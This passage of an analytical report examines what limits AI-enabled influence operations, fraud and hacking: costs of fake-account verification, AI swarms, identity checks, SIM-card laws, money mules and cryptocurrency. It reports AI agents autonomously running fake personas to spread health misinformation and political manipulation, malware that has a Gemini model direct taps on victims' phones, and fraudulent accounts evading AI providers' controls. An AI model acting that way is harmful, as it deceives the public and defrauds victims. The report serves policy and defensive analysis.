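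The International Burke Institute also borrowed reputations. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. In a sample of 36 articles attributed to experts, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The site also listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations without their agreement, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the site. They could get plenty of text by copying it, but they had to fake their credibility. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations that relied on fake journalists and a think tank, one Russian and one Iranian.

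A budget from the Rybar network also gives some idea of where the money goes. One of the network's users asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for interfering in elections, apparently in Africa. The proposal included a network of local agents and large public events, and its most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. That would buy 60 million posts at Musser's price of one cent per post.

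### Demand and attention

More accounts might not help a campaign if people don't want what it offers. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. They pointed out that false stories were already abundant and free, but the average internet user saw very few. A small group of very active users, usually strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of these stories and could already find all they wanted.

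One paper doubts that better-written misinformation would change much, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. AI can improve reliable news too. Misleading content is so rare by comparison that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation had the advantage. The paper also argues that generative AI hasn't changed the systems used to target readers, so the cost of reaching people remains a bottleneck.

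The argument is strongest for people who go looking for misinformation. Social media users also see things they never searched for, so new suppliers can still find viewers there. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reported in September on businesses that combine AI-written scripts with paid actors in sensational videos attacking Democrats. The videos were nearly identical and reached millions of viewers. Simon and his co-authors could reply that these viewers already wanted such stories and merely switched suppliers, but a propagandist who wants those viewers would still gain them.

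Most of their evidence came from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, and they acknowledged that they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. They might have missed cases like the "No Bell" articles on African news sites. In a footnote, they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots would befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, "Date Bait", that partly automated such relationships for money, but no comparable political operation has come to light.

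### Can AI agents grow an audience?

Building a following takes months of posting regularly, answering strangers and noticing what people like. A government can pay people to do this, but each additional persona takes more of their time. If AI agents can do the work instead, better models help influence operations reach more people.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. They write that one operator could run thousands of personas. The agents could map who talks to whom in a community, join it, pick up its slang and win followers. They could also test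 many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones.

Much of the supposed advantage comes from conversation. An account with no followers can still comment under a popular post, where the author's audience will see it. The August operation replied by hand to real writers on Substack and asked them to follow its channel. A swarm could hold such exchanges all day in many communities, and people in each might come to think that most other members agreed with the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They present these harms as conditional and expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement without checking who is behind it.

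Whether the work pays off depends on how long the accounts last. Suppose an operator runs $N$ accounts that each gain $g$ real followers a day, while the platform closes a fraction $h$ of them daily and the operator replaces every loss with a new account. An account then lasts $1/h$ days on average, and the total following settles at about

$$\frac{N \times g}{h}$$

Suppose a swarm has 1,000 accounts ($N$), each account gains two followers a day ($g$), and the platform closes a tenth of the accounts daily ($h$). The swarm would have about 20,000 followers. If the platform closed only one account in a hundred each day, it would have 200,000. These inputs are invented, and the totals count a person more than once if they follow several of the accounts. Agents could raise $N$ and $g$ by working harder, but only convincing behaviour lowers $h$. The price of accounts also matters, because in the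 first case the operator would need 100 new ones a day.

The most dramatic evidence that agents can do this comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that picked a 120,000-member online forum for people with health anxiety and created five personas to spread fears about a heart medicine. One posed as a doctor, another as an anxious patient and a third as a sceptic whose doubts the others could answer. Over the next few days the system spread the story to other platforms. When emotional posts did three times as well as analytical ones, it produced more emotional posts. After a week, by the paper's figures, it had reached over 85,000 people, 347 real users were repeating its claims and searches for natural heart supplements had risen by 35 per cent.

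If five new personas did achieve that in a week, it would cast serious doubt on the claim that reach limits influence operations. But Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't explain whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation, how they counted the people it reached, or how they knew that it had caused the extra searches, so the figures are hard to rely on. Their other tests, on eight language models, are clearer but don't address whether anyone would read what the models wrote. They measured the share of prompts that drew misinformation from a model, which ranged from 5.75 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 80 per cent for an open-weight model without its safeguards.

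Evidence from real platforms is more modest. In September 2026, a *New York Times* investigation found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used agents built on Chinese open-weight models to run thousands of fake accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). American officials told the newspaper this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, including opening the accounts. IntelEye, an Israeli company, bought 10,000 accounts for its agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said they were not very successful. The company has a reason to play down the effect, since Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research. Still, the agents could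 run the accounts and write comments but apparently had trouble getting people to respond.

Fake people can attract followers. In August Meta removed an Iran-linked network whose accounts posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its 31 Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes computer-generated personas used in advertising, which also gather followers and endorse brands. But their owners don't need to hide from the platform and can build up a single persona for years.

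No public case yet shows an AI swarm building a large political audience from nothing by itself. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper on Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from sets of fake personas that people still direct. It notes that the components of swarms are emerging but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. This lack of proof is fairly weak evidence that they don't work, because the technique is new and a good swarm would be hard to tell from a crowd of real people. But the case that swarms can build their own reach rests more on what agents can do in principle than on measured audiences.

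### Harm without an audience

Some campaigns don't need many readers. The Chinese "cyber special operations" spent much of their effort harassing individual dissidents. Operators spread a fake obituary of one and, by their own account, filed thousands of false complaints against another, Hui Bo, to get X to restrict his account. X had restricted it by November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't confirm why. Operators also claimed in status reports that some dissidents had posted less or given up. A threatening message only has to reach its target, so a low view count is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could make such harassment cheap and make it look spontaneous.

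Other campaigns seem to be aimed at machines. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If a model learns the network's claims, it might repeat them to people who have never visited the sites. The operators would then rely on the AI company's audience and would need websites instead of followers.

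### Reach and persuasion

People can see a message without believing it. Schroeder and colleagues recount that during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a survey about candidates might not detect. Still, a campaign can change few opinions if it mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

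The number of people persuaded is roughly the number reached multiplied by the share who change their minds. If the most popular "Fish Food" tweet persuaded one viewer in a thousand and the least popular persuaded one in ten, the first would persuade about 150 people and the second about six. The difference in reach would outweigh the second tweet's hundredfold advantage in persuasiveness.

In experiments, AI has been quite persuasive. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with a language model shifted deep-seated beliefs, and in 2021 CSET's survey found large effects from a few short messages. But participants in such studies have agreed to read what the researchers show them, unlike most people on social media. Simon, Altay and Mercier added that political advertising generally has small effects, even when campaigns tailor it to the recipient, partly because many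 people ignore it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta still considered it an open question whether foreign campaigns influence public opinion, although AI can increase their quantity and quality.

Swarms might persuade people by seeming numerous, since a claim can look more credible when many apparently independent people make it. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports a test of part of this idea on a simulated platform, where AI agents wrote posts and voted on them. When total exposure was the same, many sources had no reliable advantage over one. People may respond differently to a crowd than the agents did. A swarm that held long private conversations would come closer to the conditions of the laboratory studies than a troll farm posting into a feed did, provided that strangers were willing to talk to it.

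## How hard is it to get fake accounts and verified identities?

Every fake persona needs at least one account, and most platforms require SMS verification to open one. The texted code is supposed to show that a person is signing up. It also makes each account more expensive to create, because most people have only one or two phone numbers and a new SIM card costs money.

Verifying fake accounts costs less than it appears to, because a phone number that has verified one account on Facebook can still verify another on Amazon. Cambridge researcher Anton Dek says in the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. If a card costs $5 and its owner sells one verification on each of 100 platforms, the card adds five cents to the cost of each sale. Over the past decade, vendors have built a business on this, using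 "SIM farms" that hold thousands of cards. They recover the price of the cards by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the many smaller services. Some describe themselves as privacy companies, and many operate from countries with little legal oversight.

### What a verification costs

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of SMS verifications for 197 countries and over 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. Four of these supply the index at any one time. The largest vendor had about 16 million visits in three months of 2023, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

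A program collects each vendor's price $p_i$ and stock $s_i$, and the index weights the prices by stock:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If one vendor has 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and another has 1,000 at a dollar, the average is 19 cents. It therefore describes what is on the shelf, which may differ from what people buy. These are the averages for the year to July 2025, with the cost of a bulk order at the same price:

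| Country | Average price of a verification | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Elsewhere, 10,000 verifications cost less than many small businesses spend on a website. A Rybar user proposed spending $600,000 a year on election interference, which would buy about 2.3 million verifications in the United States.

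COTSI records stock as well as price, which is better evidence of supply than price alone. Vendors keep millions of verifications available for the US, the UK, Brazil and Canada. Demand is also high, and much of it has nothing to do with politics. Vendors sell verifications for Uber, Tinder, the gaming platform Steam, Nike and McDonald's. Min notes in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that social media companies have begun paying users for engagement, which gives people another reason to fake engagement.

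When text gets cheaper, accounts take up a larger share of a campaign's budget. Micah Musser estimated that a post cost 44 cents when a person wrote it and about one cent when a model did. If an American account costs 26 cents and publishes ten posts before the platform closes it, it adds 2.6 cents to the cost of each post. Accounts would then make up about 6 per cent of the combined cost with human writers and 72 per cent with a model, as one would expect if accounts and text are complements. Even so, the combined cost of a post would fall from 46.6 cents to 3.6 cents, so a campaign can spend most of its money on accounts without being short of them.

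Prices respond to demand. The researchers studied eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show phone numbers, so an operation has to register them in the country it is targeting, whereas few users will notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

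The price increase is indirect evidence of political activity, since the index doesn't identify buyers. It would deter few buyers. At WhatsApp's global average of $1.02 per verification, the price of 10,000 verifications would rise from $10,200 to about $11,700.

Getting new accounts is therefore rarely what limits someone with a few thousand dollars to spend. The price might still be too high for a lone teenager or for a scammer who needs 10,000 Japanese phone numbers.

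### What the price leaves out

An attempt at verification does not always produce an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of phone number used. Companies can buy virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand for business use, and many platforms have learned to reject them. A number from an ordinary operator's physical SIM looks much more like a normal customer's.

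If a buyer pays $p$ for each attempt and a fraction $q$ of attempts succeed, a working account costs $p/q$ on average. At 26 cents an attempt, a working account costs $1.24 with a 21 per cent success rate and 29 cents with a 90 per cent rate. The vendor with the higher success rate probably charges more per attempt, and some vendors may refund failures, so the real difference in cost could be smaller.

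A new account may not last, and most of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents didn't work. The hypothetical swarm that lost 100 accounts a day could replace each day's losses for $26 at the American price. But each replacement starts with no followers, so the operator has to spend time attracting readers again.

Age matters for a similar reason. An account that has posted about football for six years looks more trustworthy than one created last week, and that history can't be built quickly. Small vendors resell old accounts or build up new ones by hand, and thieves can take over a real person's account. The index covers neither practice. It also has little information on governments, which often run their own infrastructure, although Dek suspects that some outsource part of the work to smaller vendors.

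Fake engagement is priced separately from fake accounts. COTSI cites 2022 research by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments. A comment therefore cost 450 times as much as a view, perhaps because somebody had to write it, or because an account that comments is easier to catch. AI has probably lowered the cost of writing comments since then.

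### Stronger checks

Platforms and banks can ask for more than a phone number, and each further check is meant to tie the account more firmly to one real person. AI affects these checks in different ways.

| Check | What the user has to provide | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle meant to stop bots | An answer that is easy for people and hard for software | Software gets better at the puzzles themselves |
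| Phone | A number that can receive a code | Little directly; AI makes the resulting account more useful |
| Document | A picture of a passport or identity card | Forged pictures become easier to make |
| Live face | A video that matches the document | Fake video becomes more convincing |
| In person | A visit to someone who inspects the document and the holder | Little directly; people can still be bribed or hired |

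CAPTCHA puzzles are the sign-up check most likely to stop working as AI improves, because they rely on people being better at them than machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked hacking group try to use a freely available program that supposedly opens accounts automatically, including getting past the puzzle and the text-message code. This doesn't show how often the program worked or whether AI solved the puzzles.

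The phone check is different, because even very intelligent software can't receive a code without a number. Vendors had weakened the check with SIM cards years before language models could hold a conversation. AI mainly affects how much an account is worth once it has passed the check. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to seem more human and to fit in with other accounts. The university's announcement mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI for automated conversations. If agents can run such accounts, buyers should be willing to pay more for each number, so AI could increase the pressure on phone checks without being any better at passing them.

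Documents and faces are more exposed to AI because online checks often begin with an image. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often in schemes involving altered or invented identity documents. In 2025 the American standards agency NIST added defences against forged media to its guidelines for identity checks. Officials evidently take the problem seriously, but neither the warning nor the guidelines measure what share of forgeries get through.

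A picture is only one part of a document check, though. An image generator can draw a convincing passport, but it can't add the passport's number to a government register or produce the digital signature on its chip. A bank that checks with the issuer is therefore better protected than a website that looks only at a photograph. A live video of the applicant is also stronger evidence if the bank compares it with the issuer's photograph rather than one the applicant supplied.

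At the highest of NIST's three identity assurance levels, a trained employee meets the applicant in person, so a criminal using AI still needs someone to turn up. The criminal can pay an accomplice, but the accomplice has to show a real face and risks arrest each time. This route may yield ten accounts but is unlikely to yield ten thousand. In-person checks also burden honest users, some of whom have no documents or live far from an office. Proof-of-personhood credentials, which would show that a user is a distinct human being without revealing who, are one proposed way to avoid these problems.

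Strict identity checks make it more attractive to steal an account that has already passed them. Google analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends descriptions of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and follows the model's instructions about where to tap or swipe. The malware can also record the victim's PIN or lock pattern and replay it later to get back into the phone. A thief who controls a bank customer's phone may not need a forged passport, because the customer has already passed the bank's identity check. Google disabled the assets associated with the malware and found no infected apps in its store.

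### Rules on SIM cards

Roozenbeek calls the dependence on phone numbers a "choke point", meaning a step that most misusers must go through and few providers control. Several governments have begun to act on it through the telephone companies.

The UK has banned SIM farms. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) explains that the offence covers possession and supply, unless the person has a good reason or has made adequate checks. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and currently £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Ministers can extend the ban to other technologies that fraudsters are likely to exploit. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) records that the Act received Royal Assent in April 2026, although some reports in 2025 described the ban as already law. The ban was in force by early November, when Jackson (2026) reported eight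 arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen payment card details in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*.

Those arrests came from an investigation of scam texts, which are also the ban's main target. The fake-account trade uses similar equipment, so the ban could also raise the price of British verifications. Ofcom's next measure will require mobile operators, from 18 January 2027, to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send. This probably won't raise the price, because SIMs used to verify accounts mostly receive messages.

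It is too early to measure the ban's effect, but COTSI will make it possible to compare British prices with those of other countries before and after it. The election results suggest that local prices will matter less than the lowest price in the world on platforms that hide where an account was registered. If the price of a British verification rose from 10 cents to a dollar, a scammer who needed 10,000 WhatsApp accounts with British numbers would pay $10,000 instead of $1,000. A propagandist who wanted the same number of Facebook accounts could use American numbers and pay $2,600, or use numbers from a country where they are cheaper still.

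Labels showing an account's country of origin could change that. X recently began to display them, and the Cambridge researchers recommend that other platforms do the same. An operation posing as British would then have more reason to buy British numbers. The researchers warn that users can get around the labels, and many vendors already sell ways to do so.

The evidence from Russia covers a longer period but is more mixed. Since 1 September 2025, Russians may not give their phone or SIM card to anyone but close relatives. Individuals face fines of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles ($370 to $620), and organisers up to three years in prison, according to Meduza's *No more phone sharing, VPN ads, or ‘foreign agent’ teachers* (2025). Vendors responded by suspending verifications with Russian numbers, which had been among the cheapest in the world. This is the clearest sign so far that a law can cut off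 supply in one country. But vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries, so the law did little to hinder Russian campaigns aimed at foreigners.

It is much harder to tell whether fraud inside Russia fell as a result. An official, Artem Sheikin, reported fewer crimes involving mobile phones, according to www1.ru (2026), but he attributed the drop to a different measure, which lets people block remote SIM registration in their own names. Other changes came within weeks. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) describes a reported order to stop sign-up codes from reaching new users of the two apps, although some codes still got through. Heise's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* adds that Russia now limits citizens to 20 SIM cards each. Because so many restrictions came at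 about the same time, a fall in phone crime couldn't be credited to any one of them.

Rules that tie every phone number to a named person make life harder for scammers, but they also make it easier for a government to find its anonymous critics. Meduza acknowledges that phone fraud is a serious problem in Russia but considers it mainly a pretext for most of the new restrictions.

Other countries instead limit how many SIM cards each person can have. In August 2026 India told telephone companies to stop issuing connections to anyone who had reached the permitted maximum, according to IANS's *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (2026). A vendor can still recruit people to register cards on its behalf under such a limit, but it has to find and pay more of them.

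Japan and Australia are the best evidence that regulation can keep prices high, though comparing a few countries can't separate the effect of identity rules from that of expensive SIM cards. Dek thinks higher prices probably suppress malicious activity, but the index measures prices and stock, not harm. If the accounts that disappear are the ones nobody followed, higher prices might reduce the number of fake accounts without reducing the number of people they deceive.

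### Accounts for AI models

COTSI also lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications, alongside cloud companies, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. If an AI company closes a misuser's account, the misuser can try to open another, as propagandists do on X.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that state-linked hackers and criminals were obtaining AI accounts on a large scale. One China-linked group tried to use a program that registers premium accounts with AI companies and immediately cancels them, so that the user can exploit free trials and treat each account as disposable. Another China-linked group pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single interface and could share the costs. Pooling also makes it harder for a provider to see what any one user is doing. Google warned that such tools could let people resell access,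 but it did not measure how much they do.

Attackers can also steal access. In March 2026 criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a popular program that connects other software to several AI companies' models. Google warned that the attack could expose many API keys. An intruder with a stolen key can use a model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. The developers of the PROMPTSPY malware designed it so that they could replace its Gemini key remotely, presumably because they expected Google to disable the old one.

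Some of the largest known cases involve distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At COTSI's typical price of 50 cents, phone verification for all the accounts would have cost about $12,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Anthropic eventually detected the accounts, so a provider can find fake accounts that passed sign-up checks by monitoring how customers behave, though in this case the models had already given millions of answers.

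Open-weight models weaken the barrier further because their users don't need an account that the developer could suspend. They still need suitable hardware, or an account with a company that rents it out. DeepSeek and Moonshot both release open-weight models, so any capabilities those models gained from Claude are now available to people Anthropic would not have accepted as customers.

If a misuser already runs an open-weight model on their own computer, an account with a leading AI company helps them only to the extent that the company's model is better. For writing short political posts, the difference is probably close to nothing, and a ban achieves little. The difference may be much larger for finding flaws in software. The hackers in Google's report opened and pooled premium accounts even though they could have downloaded a free model, which suggests that the better models were still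 useful to them.

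## What limits fraud and hacking once messages and code are cheap?

A scammer needs to persuade far fewer people than a propagandist does, but each of them has to hand over money. OpenAI divides scams into three stages: the scammer contacts the victim, stirs up a strong emotion such as love or fear, and asks for payment. The scammer then has to move the money before a bank can take it back, and convert it into a form that nobody can trace or recover.

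### From an advertisement to a bank transfer

"Date Bait", the romance scam in OpenAI's February report, very likely originated in Cambodia. Its operators asked ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, and paid to show them on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and directed them to Telegram. There, human staff and automated replies kept the conversation going until a "mentor" took over and pressed the victim to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment by bank transfer or digital wallet. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

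ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and wrote daily reports that estimated how much each victim could still pay. Judging by what the scammers typed, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement, but acknowledges that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. Advertising explains how a scam can find victims without having followers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click costs 10 cents and one in 1,000 people who click ends up paying $200. Each click then brings in an average of 20 cents, twice its cost. If a better chatbot persuades two in 1,000, each click brings in 40 cents, and the scammer can outbid honest advertisers who earn less per click. A propagandist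 whose readers pay nothing doesn't have this income to spend on reaching more people.

"False Witness", another scam in the same report, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre, and promised to recover the losses for an upfront fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make a fake New York bar association card. In both scams, AI did work that would otherwise have needed fluent speakers of the victim's language. But the scammers still needed a way to receive the money. They used a bank account or digital wallet in "Date Bait" and cryptocurrency in "False Witness".

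### Banks and money mules

Researchers were arguing that payment is the scarce part of online crime more than a decade before ChatGPT was released. In 2011 a group of them bought products, mostly pills, fake luxury goods and pirated software, from websites advertised through spam, and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for sites advertised in over 95 per cent of the spam. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a paper by several of the same researchers, a seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the seller might lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 per cent of each merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

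Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. Brand owners also began to buy from suspicious sites and report them to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that a focused campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies did less damage, though some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. Spam was no harder to send than before, so the fall in counterfeit software sales is good evidence that access to bank accounts was what limited that trade.

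Florêncio and Herley (2011) reached a similar conclusion about theft from bank accounts in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, but with a different argument. American banks have to refund transfers that customers didn't authorise. If anyone with a password could send money irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send it to themselves and then claim a refund. Banks can't afford to allow this, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

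A thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Many mules believe that they have found a real job working from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief transfers $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission:

| | Victim | Mule | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | −$9,000 | +$900 | +$8,100 |
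| After the refund and reversal | $0 | −$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up bearing the loss, or the bank does if the mule can't pay. Most mules receive only one transfer, so each theft typically requires a new one. Passwords were far easier to get than mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, and an industry report put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mules as high as 10,000 to one. An earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, also identified mule recruitment as the bottleneck.

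Prices on underground markets supported the same conclusion. Sellers asked for at most about 5 per cent of the balance in a stolen account, leaving the rest for whoever could empty it. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of an actual sale. They also limited their argument to American consumers' bank accounts and thought that banks' fraud detection might be the bottleneck instead. In five thefts they list from small organisations, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

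Scams like "Date Bait" avoid part of this problem because the victim sends the money himself. His bank sees a real customer making a payment he intends, and he may not complain for weeks. Persuasion therefore replaces part of the mule's role in password theft, and AI makes persuasion easier. AI could also write the fake job offers that attract mules. But someone still has to own the account that receives the money, and its bank can freeze it after the first complaint.

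How much a bank recovers depends heavily on when it acts. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on an instant-payment system. With no payments blocked in advance, about 72 per cent of the value was lost when investigators could trace the money only a short way, and about 61 per cent when they could trace it further. Blocking suspicious payments before they settled cut the loss to 8 to 10 per cent. This difference is large, although the tracing results rest on assumptions that nobody has yet been able to check against real data.

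The shortage of ways to cash out also makes fraud easier to detect. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) argues that fraudsters can multiply accounts and traffic cheaply, but ways to cash out face identity checks and grow slowly. Organised groups therefore send the proceeds of many small frauds through a few accounts, which look suspicious even though each fraud may look harmless.

### What cryptocurrency changed

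Cryptocurrency lets a criminal receive money without a bank or a money mule. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) points out that people who sell goods through spam need credible websites, reliable payment processing and banks willing to take the money. The paper studies a simpler scheme, emails that threaten to expose the recipient's sexual secrets unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. The sender has no goods to deliver and needs only a Bitcoin address to collect the money.

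Customers do not always follow a criminal business to cryptocurrency, though. In 2014 researchers worked with PayPal against services that knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) reports that this made it harder and riskier for the services to accept PayPal and pushed them towards Bitcoin. One large service's monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000, according to PYMNTS. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined the same service's leaked customer database and found that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

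Cryptocurrency has become more familiar since then, so fewer customers might give up today. A person who wants to attack a website can also decide to give up the purchase, which is harder for a company whose files a criminal has locked. Cryptocurrency therefore probably helped extortion more than it helped the sale of illegal goods and services to casual buyers.

Most criminals also want to spend the money eventually. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) cites an analysis of 182 Bitcoin addresses belonging to 56 members of the Conti ransomware gang. Exchanges were involved in 71 per cent of their transactions, and only 8 per cent involved mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where they came from. A company that runs an exchange can ask for identity documents and freeze accounts, much as a bank can.

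Thieves have partly moved away from exchanges run by companies. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) reports that these exchanges were the top destination for stolen funds in 2018 but became less important in 2019. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) describes a shift to decentralised exchanges, which don't check customers' identities, and notes that criminals now automate much of their laundering.

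The same paper found that fraudsters commonly tell victims of fake investment schemes to open accounts at well-established exchanges. The victim passes the identity check, buys the cryptocurrency and sends it to the fraudster's address, which requires no check. A chatbot can patiently guide a nervous beginner through these steps, with clear explanations in the right language. AI can therefore help a fraudster get paid without opening an account itself.

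### How fraudsters use AI

Online forums give some idea of which parts of fraud AI has reached. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments, dating from 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on a dark-web forum. It sorted the communities into six stages: hacking tools, stolen data, fraud techniques, forged identities, attacks on banks, and laundering. It found that generative AI had spread quickly through the communities where people exchange knowledge but had had little effect on the operational stages.

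The two communities for attacks on banks and laundering produced under 5 per cent of all the posts and comments, so they would mention AI less often anyway. Launderers may also have more reason to keep their methods secret. Even so, the pattern fits the view that AI helps people prepare for fraud more than it helps them collect the money.

Sundriyal and colleagues also found that the communities for tools, data and techniques shared many members, while those for forgery, bank attacks and laundering each had largely separate members. Someone who learns to write good scam messages on such a forum probably won't already know a launderer and must still find one.

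For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They found that AI had done little to disrupt the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners got less from AI coding tools than from the ready-made scripts they already had, and most of the benefit went to skilled people. AI had made more difference to bot farming, the first messages in scams and some romance fraud. They identified "boring" work, such as administration, customer management and cashing out, as a key barrier to growth.

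AI can already do some of that boring work, as the translations and staff reports in "Date Bait" illustrate. Hughes and colleagues imagine a more disruptive future in which one person buys a package that automates the work of a whole criminal gang. The package could replace the gang's staff, but its owner would still need accounts to receive money.

Loss figures are a more direct test of whether access limits fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues cite over 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. All cyber-enabled crime in the United States cost $16.6 billion in 2024. AI-enabled fraud is already substantial, but these figures don't measure how much victims would have lost to scammers without AI. Some victims also never find out they were talking to a machine.

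### What a hacker still needs

Hackers need less outside help than scammers do. Their targets' computers are already connected to the internet, so hackers don't have to build an audience, and they may be able to get in through a software flaw without fooling anyone. Finding flaws mainly takes skill and time, and better models can supply both.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled hackers has long protected most organisations. Because a sophisticated attack took so much work, attackers reserved it for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. AI agents can attack thousands of small targets cheaply and make money even if most attempts fail. They can also search each victim's files for whatever is most valuable, which used to take too long to be worthwhile.

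Their argument depends on how much it costs to collect the money. Suppose an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the victim then pays $V$, and negotiating, collecting and laundering the payment costs $m$. The attempt is worth making if

$$p\,(V - m) > c$$

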